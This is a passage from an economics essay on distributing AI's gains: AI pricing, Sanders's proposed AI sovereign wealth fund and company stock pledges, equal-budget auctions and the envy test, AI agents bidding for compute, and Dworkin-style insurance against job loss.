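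Low prices give the most to people who use the product most and nothing to those who don't use it, such as the farmer who has never been online. For this reason Korinek and Schnidman suggest charging different prices, with lower ones for people in poor countries. In the last column of the table, the company charges $40 only to those who value the tutor at $90. Everyone gets a tutor, and $48 million of rent remains for people who have no use for one. This works only if the company can tell the two groups apart and stop them from reselling to each other.

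Korinek and Schnidman add that using the AI first for research and investment, rather than consumption, can increase growth and welfare. They also warn that competitive markets would neglect safety, so a developer can't rely on competition alone to lower prices.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) gives a formula for how a company's motives affect the price it sets. A company that wants only profit sets its price P so that (P − MC)/P = 1/ε, where MC is marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, and ε measures how strongly sales respond to price. If ε is 2 and marginal cost is $20, the price is $40. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M that reflects the company's motives. Caring about users' welfare lowers M, and caring about workers whose jobs AI disrupts raises it. In the same example, the price falls to about $27 if M is 0.5 and to the marginal cost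 of $20 if M is 0.

They use American data to calculate prices for an AI that could do each of 525 jobs at half the cost of a worker. For every job, the benefit of cheaper production far outweighs the harm from greater inequality, so a company that values both profit and welfare should price closer to marginal cost. A company that cares mainly about stability in the labour market should charge more than the profit-maximising price, but only in the first years, while workers adjust. One limit of the formula is that, at a price of $20, the tutor company would cover its wages but have nothing left for the investors who put up $200 million.

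The main reason not to rely on low prices alone is that some workers lose their jobs. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find that these workers can suffer a "double harm": their real wages may fall when AI is cheap, and fall again if companies with market power raise its price. Jackson and Kanik find that a monopolist's profit is too small at first to compensate these workers, but eventually becomes large enough to maintain their old level of consumption. Until then, Jackson and Kanik would also tax the workers whose skills go into building AI, because those workers' pay rises fastest.

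### Half the stock

A company's stock can be valuable before the company has made a profit. Prospect reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken in tens of billions of dollars while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money. A rule that shared their profits would so far have distributed almost nothing. Yet investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, because the price of stock depends on expected future profits. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that Sanders justified taxing stock by telling the Senate that it was far more valuable than profits.

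A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders would require AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including sales from data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part. Each year the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its market value through direct payments to Americans and spending on health care, education and housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

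Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. If all of it went into direct payments, each of 340 million Americans would get about $1,030 a year. An American translator who had lost $30,000 a year to AI would get back about a thirtieth of the loss. The same money divided among the world's 8.2 billion people would be about $43 each. That would raise the income of the farmer on $1,000 a year by about 4 per cent, but the bill would pay only Americans. Prospect notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so the payout equals about 3 per cent of their wages.

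The payments would also be less steady than a pension. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell a twentieth of its stock every year to raise the cash. If share prices then stayed flat for ten years, the yearly payment would fall to about $620. It would grow only if the stock returned more than 5 per cent a year. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the stock, but if the stock lost half its value, everyone's payment would also fall by half.

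Norway's oil fund is the usual comparison. It holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, compared with about $20,600 for each American in Sanders's fund. Norway also invested its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, while Sanders's fund would start with only AI company stock.

A public fund that owns half of a company's stock is entitled to half of all its profit, including the ordinary return on capital as well as the rent. In the simpler version of the tutor company, the $100 fee brought in $80 million of profit, of which $60 million was rent. The fund and the investors would each get $40 million, which for the investors is a 20 per cent return on the $200 million they put in. At a fee of $40, the profit is only $20 million, all of it the ordinary return on capital. The fund would get $10 million, and the investors' return would fall to 5 per cent,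 half of what they could have earned elsewhere. A fixed half share therefore takes too little when the company charges monopoly prices and too much when it doesn't.

A surprise levy on companies that already exist can't discourage the investment that built them. Korinek and Lockwood find that such a levy is better in theory than taxing the ordinary return on capital year after year. They reject it in practice because investors who have seen one levy will fear another. Under Sanders's bill, investors would be certain of another, since any new company would owe half its stock once its AI sales reached $200 million. An investor who needs a stake to end up worth $110 would have to look for ventures that promised $220 before the levy. A company with sales of $199 million could keep all its stock by turning customers away. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the bands of the Windfall Clause to avoid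 such a sudden jump.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to weaken American AI companies and drive them abroad. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes two rules that partly address this. A company that moved abroad would still owe the stock if its managers stayed in the United States or if most of its shareholders remained the same. Any customer buying more than $25 million of AI would also have to report the purchase to the tax authorities, which would make sales harder to hide. Neither rule would stop investors from backing foreign companies instead.

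Companies could also exploit the split between AI and other business. Most large technology companies make their money from phones, software or shopping, and now use AI throughout. Each would have a reason to place its most valuable patents and contracts on the side of the business it gets to keep.

### Owners who also regulate

The stock in Sanders's fund would carry voting rights. A seven-member commission would use them to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's financial solvency.

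Those aims conflict over prices. When the tutor's fee falls from $100 to $40, a public that owns half the company loses $30 million of profit and gains $60 million as users. The lower fee would leave people better off overall, but anyone judging the commission by its fund would see that the fund had lost three quarters of its value. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, which is otherwise sympathetic, adds that Americans' income would depend on companies that replace workers and burn large amounts of fossil fuel.

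The same conflict arises with OpenAI's much smaller offer. In April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly discussing giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI's stock. He wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to do the same. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) pointed out that the government would have a conflict of interest in regulating a company it partly owned. Prospect suggests that 5 per cent might be a bargain for OpenAI if it made the government reluctant to regulate, and notes that Norway still issues licences to drill for oil in the Arctic.

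A gift of 5 per cent is a tenth of what Sanders wants. Even if every company covered by the bill gave 5 per cent, the fund would hold about $700 billion and could pay each American about $103 a year, or everyone in the world about $4. Non-voting shares would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the government would still want the share price to rise.

Americans seem to like the larger plan. Financial Express reports that in a June 2026 Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 69 per cent supported "forcing" AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. President Trump also spoke in June of AI companies "giving back something to the public". But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January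 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

OpenAI's offer hasn't become a definite plan either. By October, Altman had spoken to lawmakers of both parties about sharing stock with the public, but the companies had not settled how their schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That month Anthropic instead pledged 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to its own fund, which might give to charities or pay particular groups of people. At the $965 billion valuation, the pledge was worth about $48 billion. Anthropic keeps control of the fund, and nobody outside the company has a definite claim on the money. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November, as Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports, so anyone can now work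 out the pledge's value from the share price.

### Stock as insurance

Korinek and Lockwood view public funds and windfall clauses favourably, mainly because they work as insurance. If AI progress stalls, AI stock will pay little, but most people will still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, governments will lose much of their income tax revenue, but the stock will probably be worth far more. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend building up public holdings before labour loses its importance. They prefer funds that buy stock with tax revenue, which avoids both the fear of expropriation and the damage done by taxing ordinary returns.

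Buying stock redistributes much less than taking it. Suppose a share sells for $100 today and will be worth either $180 next year if AI booms or $40 if it disappoints, with equal chances. A government that buys the share can expect $110 on average, a gain of $10, like any other investor. Under Sanders's bill, the government would pay nothing and could expect the full $110. The price already includes the profits that investors expect, so a government that buys stock pays the existing owners for those profits. The purchase still insures the public against surprises, because the share is worth $180 if AI booms, which is when workers most need help. But the United States runs a budget deficit, so it would probably have to borrow to buy the stock, and taxpayers would still owe the $100 if AI disappointed.

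A fund that buys its stock could at least choose which companies to invest in. The Windfall Trust, quoted by Financial Express, notes that the best investment for citizens may be a foreign AI company, while their government wants to build up the domestic industry. For a country with no large AI companies, foreign stock may be the only insurance of this kind.

Governments could also give the stock directly to individuals, an arrangement known as universal basic capital. It would pay people in money, whereas universal basic compute would give them AI processing capacity. Individual ownership would prevent the government from controlling the shareholder votes, but it leaves open whether people may sell. Someone short of cash might sell their $20,600 of stock in the first week and have nothing left when AI took their job. A public fund that keeps the stock and pays out only income protects people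 from that, but it also decides for them how much risk to take.

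## How an equal-budget auction divides resources

A share of profits or stock gives everyone the same thing, whatever they want to do with it. An equal-budget auction gives everyone the same number of tokens to spend and puts all the shared resources up for sale. These tokens are play money, not the tokens of language models. Prices rise and fall until people want to buy exactly what is available. Buyers end up with different bundles, but the division is considered fair because it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's bundle.

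### The envy test

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the test in 1953, after working it out in conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, according to Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007). It became widely known only after Duncan Foley proposed it in 1967. If x_i is the bundle that person i receives and u_i(x) is how much a bundle x is worth to that person, a division passes the test when u_i(x_i) ≥ u_i(x_j) for every pair of people i and j.

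Each comparison in that formula uses only one person's preferences. Ana and Ben each consider whether they would swap bundles, but nobody has to work out which of them is happier. The rule that sends each dollar where it does the most good needs the much stronger assumption that people with the same income benefit equally from an extra dollar. The test also has little to do with envy as an emotion. The division fails if Ben would rather have Ana's bundle than his own, even if he is delighted that she got it.

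Identical bundles always pass the envy test, since nobody can gain by swapping, but they can be very wasteful. Bartkowiak (2026), in *Envy-free is fair enough*, gives the example of two people with the same shoe size. One owns a comfortable pair and the other a stylish pair that hurts. If they swap left shoes, each has the same mismatched pair and no reason to envy the other, but both would rather have a matching pair, even the painful one. Economists call a division efficient if no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called a division fair only if it was efficient and passed the envy test.

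### Dworkin's island

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin brought the test into political philosophy with a 1981 essay on equality. He drew heavily on Foley and Varian, according to the *Editors' Note* to Varian's 1985 essay *Dworkin on Equality of Resources*. In that essay, Varian admitted that economists had seldom managed to explain these ideas to non-economists, and praised Dworkin for making them readable.

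Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who have no belongings and want to divide a resource-rich, uninhabited island fairly. Giving everyone an identical bundle of resources would ignore their different tastes. Making everyone equally satisfied would give people with expensive tastes much more than people with modest ones, as Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) points out. For example, a man who could be happy only with the whole beach would get all of it, even if others wanted to use it too.

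According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, Dworkin found that a division can pass the envy test and still look unfair, so the test alone isn't enough. Suppose someone trades everything on the island for tinned sardines and gives each survivor the same number of tins. No survivor would want to swap shares, but one who hates sardines would have good reason to complain.

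Dworkin's solution was an auction in which each survivor gets an equal number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer divides the island's resources into lots and announces a price for each one, and the survivors say what they would buy. The auctioneer then raises the price of any lot that several people want, lowers the price of any lot that nobody wants, and repeats this until every lot has exactly one buyer. The survivor who hates sardines can now bid for other resources before anyone turns them into sardines.

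The price of a lot depends on how much other people want it. In Pomona College's example, a tiny flat in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming can be equal shares, because many more people want to live in Manhattan. In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, Dworkin measured the resources devoted to a person's life by asking "how important, in fact, that resource is for others". He thought that nobody could say what an equal share was without a market, although people usually blame markets for inequality. His argument supports only a market that everyone enters with the same amount of money, and no existing market comes close to that.

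### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben are sharing 100 units of compute and 100 units of data access. A unit of data access might be an hour's use of a medical database that can serve only a limited number of users at once. Each has 100 tokens, which are worth nothing after the sale. Ana runs simulations and spends three quarters of her budget on compute, whatever the prices. Ben studies patient records and spends three quarters of his on data.

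The auctioneer might start by asking 2 tokens for a unit of compute and half a token for a unit of data. Ana would then order 37.5 units of compute and Ben 12.5, so half the compute would be left over. They would also order 200 units of data between them, twice as much as there is. The auctioneer would then lower the price of compute and raise the price of data.

| Price of compute | Price of data | Compute ordered | Data ordered |
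|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50 | 200 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 80 | 125 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

In this case the prices can be calculated directly, because Ana always spends 75 tokens on compute and Ben always spends 25. The 100 units of compute must therefore sell for 100 tokens in total, or 1 token each. The same calculation gives a price of 1 token per unit of data. Ana therefore gets 75 units of compute and 25 of data, and Ben gets 25 units of compute and 75 of data.

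To check whether Ana or Ben would rather have the other's bundle, we need to know how much each bundle is worth to them. Ana's spending fits the formula u = c^(3/4) × d^(1/4), where u is the value to her of c units of compute and d units of data. One more unit of compute adds 3u/(4c), and one more unit of data adds u/(4d). She does best when her last token would add the same value spent on either resource, which happens exactly when she spends three times as much on compute as on data. Ben's formula is the same with compute and data reversed.

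| Bundle | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 75 compute, 25 data | 57 | 33 |
| 25 compute, 75 data | 33 | 57 |
| 50 compute, 50 data | 50 | 50 |

A value of 57 means that Ana likes her bundle as much as she would like 57 units of each resource. Ana and Ben each prefer their own bundle to the other's and to an equal split. Each is as well off as if the equal split were 14 per cent larger, although the total amount of compute and data is the same. They could have reached the same result by each starting with 50 units of both resources and trading 25 units of Ana's data for 25 units of Ben's compute.

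Ana's share also depends on Ben's preferences. If he liked compute as much as she does, together they would spend 150 tokens on it, and its price would be 1.50. Data would cost 0.50, and each of them would get 50 units of compute and 50 of data. Ana's 75 tokens would buy 50 units of compute instead of 75 because Ben would want compute more, which would raise its price.

### Why the auction passes the test

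The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The auction aims to reach an equal-budget equilibrium, which consists of a price for each resource and a bundle for each person. In this equilibrium, everyone has the bundle they like best among those they can afford with the same budget B, and the bundles add up to exactly what was for sale.

Nobody envies anyone else's bundle. Ben's bundle cost no more than B, so Ana could have bought it with her own B tokens. She chose a different one, so she doesn't prefer Ben's.

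Everyone also does at least as well as under an equal split. If n people each have B tokens, they spend n × B in total, since nobody has a reason to keep any. All the resources together therefore cost n × B, and an equal portion of each one costs B, so anyone who preferred that portion could have bought it.

The proof that the auction wastes nothing is by contradiction. Suppose some other division would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new bundle must cost more than B at the auction's prices, because otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least B, because anyone who could get an equally good bundle for less could have spent the difference on a little more of something and been better off. The new bundles together would then cost more than n × B. But everything for sale costs exactly n × B, so the new division would hand out more than there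 is.

This last proof assumes that everyone would like a little more of something and cares only about their own bundle. If Ana uses her compute to send Ben spam, a division that gave her less compute and more of something else might be better for both of them. An auction of compute would need separate rules against harmful uses.

Many efficient divisions pass the envy test without equal budgets. Between Ana and Ben, these range from one that gives Ana about 63 units of compute and 16 of data to one that gives her about 84 and 37. The first is worth only 45 to Ana, so she would rather have an equal split. Thomson notes that for two people, some efficient divisions that pass the test are often worse for one of them than an equal split. The auction's equal budgets rule these out. In a very large population with smoothly varying tastes, the range shrinks, and economists have proved under certain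 technical conditions that only equal-budget divisions remain.

Equal budgets need a justification from outside the auction. Someone who thinks that contributors deserve more could hand out tokens in proportion to the text each person wrote, which would give the programmer in the earlier example three times as many as the translator, and the farmer none. The sale could still be efficient, but the translator would have too few tokens to buy the programmer's bundle and might well envy it. Equal budgets therefore suit arguments that people have equal claims, such as those based on common ownership.

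### AI agents as bidders

Few people would want to bid for compute themselves, but AI agents could do it for them. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose such an auction, modelled on Dworkin's. They expect AI agents to trade with one another in huge numbers and faster than people can follow, and they worry that users with the best agents will get the best deals.

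Under this proposal, each user would receive the same amount of a digital currency, which an agent would use on the user's behalf. The agents would bid against each other for shared resources, such as compute, access to private datasets, specialised tools, and priority slots that let a task jump the queue. Users would have to give permission, and large bids might need further approval. The agents would also need to understand their users well enough to know what a priority slot is worth to them.

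Unlike the clamshells on the island, this currency would still be useful after a sale. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment, then spends it on something that matters more to its user. Tomašev and colleagues therefore count unspent currency as part of each person's bundle when they apply the envy test. Users would also get new currency from time to time, so that prices could follow changes in what people want.

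A market that never closes makes the envy test harder to pass, because the proof relies on everyone facing the same prices. Suppose Ana's agent buys its 75 units of compute and 25 of data on Monday, when both cost 1 token per unit. Ben's agent starts shopping on Tuesday, when compute costs 2. Ana's bundle would now cost 175 tokens, so Ben can't afford it and may envy her, even though they started with equal budgets. The organisers could avoid this by collecting orders for a day or a week and selling everything at once at a single set of prices. But this would work poorly for priority slots, because people often need them at short notice.

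People who don't take part in an auction get nothing from it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the auction would need additional arrangements for anyone who has no AI agent or doesn't want one to bid. The farmer who has never been online could receive the same currency as everyone else and have no use for it. Letting the farmer sell it for ordinary money would help, and Tomašev and colleagues consider allowing such exchanges under regulation. But then rich users could buy the currency and enter the auction with far more than anyone else. The farmer might be happy with the deal, but the farmer's share would in effect be a cash payment whose size would depend on what rich users were willing to pay for compute.

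Fake accounts are a more basic threat. If Ana registers twice, she has 200 tokens to Ben's 100. The price of compute rises to 1.75 and the price of data to 1.25. Ana gets about 86 units of compute and 40 of data, leaving Ben with 14 and 60. Ben's bundle is now worth 42 to him, less than an equal split, and he would rather have Ana's. An AI agent could open thousands of accounts, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each one belongs to a different human. In some systems, other verified users vouch for a person. Worldcoin, a project that issues digital identities, scans people's irises instead. Both methods have drawbacks, and the second would require people to accept a scan before they could claim their share.

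Tomašev and colleagues concede that even with honest accounts and equal budgets, a user with a better agent might bid more cleverly or get more out of the same compute.

### Honest and dishonest bids

The proof assumes that people order what they really want at the announced prices, but they may do better by misstating what they want. Suppose Ana tells the auctioneer that she would spend only 60 tokens on compute. The price of compute falls to 0.85, the price of data rises to 1.15, and she ends up with about 71 units of compute and 35 of data. That bundle is worth 59 to her, compared with 57 if she had told the truth, while Ben's bundle falls in value to him from 57 to 53.

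However much Ana lies, Ben still can't end up envying her or doing worse than an equal split, because he buys the best bundle that 100 tokens can get him at the final prices, and both her bundle and an equal split are within his budget. In a sale with a million separate bidders, one person's lie would hardly move prices, so the liar would gain almost nothing. But if a few AI companies supplied the agents for all those bidders, each company could move prices by having its agents bid together.

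The rules of an auction affect how much bidders gain by hiding what they want. The simplest kind is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies such auctions in a market where AI agents bid for the right to answer users' prompts. Suppose a prompt is worth 10 cents to one agent and 8 cents to another. If the first bids 6 cents, hoping for a larger profit, and the second bids 7, the prompt goes to the agent that values it less. Trivedi and colleagues find that competition limits this loss when several agents usually place a high value on the same prompt, for instance because cheap copies of the best models perform almost as well. They study the total value created rather than fairness between users, so their market does not use equal budgets.

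The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has dealt with both problems. It used to have students bid artificial points for places on its business courses. Students spent their effort guessing what others would bid, and many found the results unfair. Bartkowiak describes how the school replaced this auction with one in which students report how much they want each course, and a computer looks for prices at which everyone gets the best timetable within their budget. When the economists Eric Budish and Judd Kessler tested the method, it reduced envy significantly, although 31 per cent of students still envied somebody.

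Some of that envy is unavoidable because students can't share a place on a course. If two students have the same budget and both want the last place above all else, then at any price either both can afford it or it stays empty. Wharton's method therefore gives students slightly different budgets, so that one can outbid the other. Priority slots for AI tasks would raise the same problem, but compute is much easier to divide because a provider can sell it by the minute.

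### Using an imagined auction

The auctioneer on Dworkin's island stands for the market. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Equality* explains that he never seriously proposed to auction all of a society's resources. A government can use an imaginary auction as a standard, by working out what everyone could have bought with equal budgets and then adjusting taxes and payments to match. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown, 2010) describes how Dworkin used imaginary insurance in this way, judging real taxes and welfare payments by the insurance people would have bought from an equal starting point.

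Suppose Ana already owns 90 units of compute and 60 of data, and Ben owns the other 10 and 40. In an equal-budget auction, both resources would cost 1 token a unit. At those prices, Ana owns 150 tokens' worth and Ben owns 50, when a fair share would be 100 each. The government can therefore charge Ana 50 tokens and pay them to Ben, without confiscating any chips or holding an auction. If Ana and Ben then trade, they end up with the same bundles the auction would have given them.

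The right prices for this calculation are the ones that would hold if wealth were already equal, and nobody can look those up. Prices in the existing market would give the wrong result. Before the tax, Ana is much richer than Ben and spends most of her wealth on compute, which makes compute expensive. If they trade freely from their starting holdings, a unit of compute will cost about 1.83 times as much as a unit of data. Valuing everything at those prices, with the total kept at 200 tokens, puts Ana's holdings at 159 tokens, so she would owe 59 tokens instead of 50. Monopoly prices, such as the tutor company's $100, would also distort the calculation.

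In a real auction, people reveal what they want through their orders. Thomson cites work showing that market prices need less information than any other method of reaching an efficient division that passes the envy test. For an imagined auction, officials would have to estimate what people want to calculate the right prices. If they wrongly believed that Ben wanted compute as much as Ana does, they would set the prices at 1.50 and 0.50 and charge Ana 65 tokens instead of 50. Anyone who owned a lot of compute would have a reason to persuade officials that people didn't want it much.

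An imagined auction still has practical advantages. It can include the farmer, who doesn't need an account, an agent or an iris scan to receive a payment. It can also pay in money, so the farmer doesn't have to find a buyer for unwanted compute. A real auction would be more useful when people need the resource itself and might not be able to buy it, as when a hospital's urgent task is stuck in a queue.

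Both versions require a decision about what belongs in the pool. The comparison with the island is weakest here, because people have to build data centres, and they would stop if the government auctioned all the compute and paid them nothing. An imagined auction can allow for this by subtracting the cost of producing the resources from the pool. Suppose Ana built 40 of her 90 units of compute at a cost of 1 token each. The common pool is then worth 160 tokens instead of 200, and a fair share of it is 80. Keeping the prices at 1 for simplicity, Ana holds 110 tokens' worth of the pool, so she owes Ben 30 instead of 50. A real auction could do something similar if the government bought compute at the market price and gave everyone an equal budget to bid for it, though taxpayers would first have to pay for the compute.

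## What equal budgets leave unequal: talent, handicap and better AI agents

An equal-budget auction divides only things outside people, such as compute and data. It does nothing about differences in how much people can earn, how much care they need and how well their AI agents serve them. Economists first encountered this problem when they applied the envy test to people who work.

### When people work

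Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten hours a day to divide between work and leisure. Ana produces $30 worth of goods an hour and Ben $5. An hour of leisure is worth $20 to Ana and $10 to Ben. To avoid waste, each should work only if an hour of their work produces more than an hour of their leisure is worth. So Ana should work all ten hours and Ben none, which gives them $300 to share.

Ana has no leisure, and ten hours of it would be worth $200 to her, so she will envy Ben unless her income is at least $200 higher than his. Ben's leisure is worth only $100 to him, so he will envy Ana if her income is more than $100 higher. No way of sharing the $300 meets both conditions. (Making Ben work and giving Ana all the goods would also count as efficient, but he would envy her even more.) If Ana gets $225 and Ben $75, each would rather have the other's bundle. They can't both gain by swapping, as they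 could with ordinary goods, because in ten hours at Ana's job Ben would produce $50 instead of $300.

The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved in 1974 that when people with different skills produce what they consume, there may be no efficient division that passes the envy test. Equal treatment is still possible, but it is inefficient. Ana and Ben could both work ten hours and take $175 each, but Ben's work would then add $50 of goods and use up leisure he values at $100.

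Thomson reports that the conflict disappears when everyone has the same abilities or the same tastes, and in some economies where less productive people need more pay to give up an hour of leisure. If Ana valued her leisure at $10 an hour and Ben valued his at $20, any income gap between $100 and $200 would satisfy both.

Pazner and Schmeidler's obstacle also depends on labour, since an hour of Ana's time is both an input and something she wants for herself. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, shows that efficient, envy-free divisions exist under standard assumptions when people can use the inputs only for production. Chips come close to being such inputs. If AI did all the work, nobody's skills would earn anything and the obstacle would be gone. Kranich argues, however, that the envy test is a poor measure of fairness in such an economy.

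For economies where people still work, Varian proposed an adjusted test, in which Ben must count the hours he would need to produce what Ana produces. He would need 60 hours to make $300 worth of goods, so he has no complaint however much she keeps. Thomson points out that this lets talented people keep the benefits of their talent, which is hard to defend if they were born with it. At the opposite extreme, another proposal gives everyone an equal share of everything, including everyone's time.

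### Auctioning talent

Ana's ten hours are worth $300 at $30 an hour, and Ben's ten are worth $50 at $5 an hour. If they share the total equally, each gets $175. Ben can buy back his whole day for $50 and spend the other $125 on goods. Ana can't afford a day off, because $175 buys back fewer than six of her ten hours, even if she spends nothing on food. Her leisure costs more because of her talent, and she may well envy Ben.

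Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented. In an example that Brown quotes, Adrian could earn a huge income from farming but would rather write mediocre poetry. Other survivors on the island would bid heavily for his labour. Either one of them would win and own his working time, or Adrian would outbid them and have to farm to recover the cost. Dworkin therefore kept talents out of the auction.

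Critics have questioned whether this is really slavery. Brown describes one reply, that Adrian merely has an expensive taste for leisure, and Dworkin usually expects people to pay for their own expensive tastes. Dworkin answers that treating people as equals includes leaving them enough freedom to choose an occupation. This is a good reason to keep people's time out of the pool, but it doesn't come from the envy test. If that time isn't auctioned, Claude, a less talented survivor, may envy Adrian's income and talent. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) concludes that egalitarians can't justify the resulting inequality. Dworkin needed another way to reduce it, and chose insurance.

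### Insurance against losing work to AI

Dworkin distinguished option luck, which people accept by taking a known risk, from brute luck, which they couldn't have chosen. If two gamblers make the same bet, the loser would like the winner's chips, but both took the same risk. Dworkin therefore counted the gamble as part of each person's bundle, according to Pomona College. Insurance turns brute luck into option luck because people can decide whether to insure.

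If Ben is blind and spends 40 of his 100 tokens on an AI system that describes his surroundings, he has 60 left for everything that Ana buys with 100. Nobody can insure against a disability they already have, so Dworkin asked what insurance people with equal money would have bought if they had known how common blindness was but not who would be blind. Under his proposal, the government collects the average premium from everyone and pays the benefit to blind people.

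Dworkin treated low earning power the same way. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Dworkin and the Social Safety Net* (2023), the insurance policy pays the difference between the income it covers and the income the person has "an opportunity to earn".

Suppose 1,000 office workers earn $60,000 each. They know that AI will reduce the earning power of 200 of them to $20,000, but not which 200. Each worker has a 20 per cent chance of receiving an insurance payout of x, and administration adds a quarter to the cost of every payout, so the premium is 0.2 × 1.25 × x, or 0.25x. A worker whose earning power doesn't fall ends up with 60,000 − 0.25x, and one whose earning power falls ends up with 20,000 + 0.75x.

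If the logarithm of income measures well-being, the workers will choose the payout x that maximises 0.8 × ln(60,000 − 0.25x) + 0.2 × ln(20,000 + 0.75x). That payout is about $26,700, and the premium for it is about $6,700.

| Income after premium and payout | Job survives | Job goes |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Policy they would choose | $53,300 | $40,000 |
| Full cover | $50,000 | $50,000 |

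Full insurance cover would make everyone equal, but the extra administration makes it slightly too expensive. Dworkin likewise expected people to insure for a modest income rather than a film star's.

A government can get the same result without anyone selling these policies, by taxing each worker $6,700 and paying $26,700 to each of the 200. Unlike simple compensation for lost pay, this benefit grows with the gains from AI. If the surviving jobs paid $90,000, the same calculation would give a payout of about $50,700, and the people who lost their jobs would end up with $58,000.

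The premium could be a fixed sum or a share of income. Dworkin rejected fixed premiums for high levels of cover because someone who turned out to have a film star's talents might have to act full time to pay them. He thought people would prefer premiums that took a rising percentage of their income, like a progressive income tax. Pomona College objects that his argument shows only that the rich would pay more dollars, which would also happen with a flat percentage. In the example, a flat rate of about 13 per cent would raise the same money, taking $7,700 from each worker on $60,000 and $2,600 from each worker on $20,000.

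Payouts follow a stricter rule than premiums because they depend on what people could earn, not what they do earn. Brown gives the example of two people insured for an income at the thirtieth percentile, which is more than 30 per cent of people earn. Jane could earn far more, so she can take an easier job, pay a lower premium and still live decently. John can earn exactly the insured income, so if he works less, he falls below it and receives nothing. Brown calls this the slavery of the not so talented. Claimants would also have to prove that they couldn't earn more, perhaps after retraining, which would be hard for a translator while AI was changing which skills paid.

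### Limits of imaginary insurance

The calculation requires known odds, but nobody knows what fraction of jobs transformative AI will replace. It also requires that some workers earn enough to pay the premiums. If AI cut all 1,000 workers to $20,000, none of them could, and the money would have to come from owners of AI. Dworkin's approach can include owners, because it can assume that people know neither their future talents nor their future stock holdings. But the insurance pool then has to cover income from capital as well as wages.

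A more basic complaint is that nobody ever bought the policy. A person who chose to go without insurance may have to live with the consequences, but that doesn't apply to someone who merely would have chosen to. Pomona College also notes that the average policy might not pay enough to house and feed a disabled person. The imagined purchase is best understood as an estimate of a reasonable level of support, which other moral arguments, such as need, might then justify raising.

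In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams and Otsuka disagree about whether insurance achieves equality. Otsuka objects that people who bought partial cover and then went blind still envy those who can see, just as the workers left with $40,000 would rather have the $53,300. But removing all envy after the event could be ruinous, because no amount of money fully compensates for some disabilities. Otsuka thinks strict equality of resources would then require "mutually shared misery", and so prefers to balance equality against other values.

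Dworkin replied that equality requires people to face the same risks, not to end up equal. Otsuka answers with the example of a terrible illness that strikes at random, and for which scientists then discover a cheap cure. The cure surely brings society closer to equality, even though everyone faced the same risk before. Williams responds that Dworkin's theory is meant to guide decisions, so it needn't imply that a society is unjust for lacking a cure that nobody could have provided. That reply seems weaker for job losses from AI, because governments and companies can partly control how many people lose their work. A fair benchmark therefore can't simply take the 20 per cent as given.

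### Scarce jobs

Even people with identical talents can end up unequal if there aren't enough jobs. In an example from Pomona College, people without work during a recession would gladly exchange their leisure for someone else's job and pay. In the 1990s the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs extended the equal-budget auction to this case by treating jobs as scarce resources. He would tax the rents in people's wages to fund an unconditional income for everyone.

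Suppose 100 people would each do a certain job for as little as $30,000, but there are only 60 jobs, which pay $50,000 each. The $20,000 difference is the rent on each job, for a total of $1.2 million. Shared equally among all 100 people, that gives everyone $12,000. Workers pay in $20,000 and get $12,000 back, so they end up with $42,000, while people without jobs have $12,000. The $30,000 gap is exactly the least anyone would accept for doing the job, so nobody envies anyone else.

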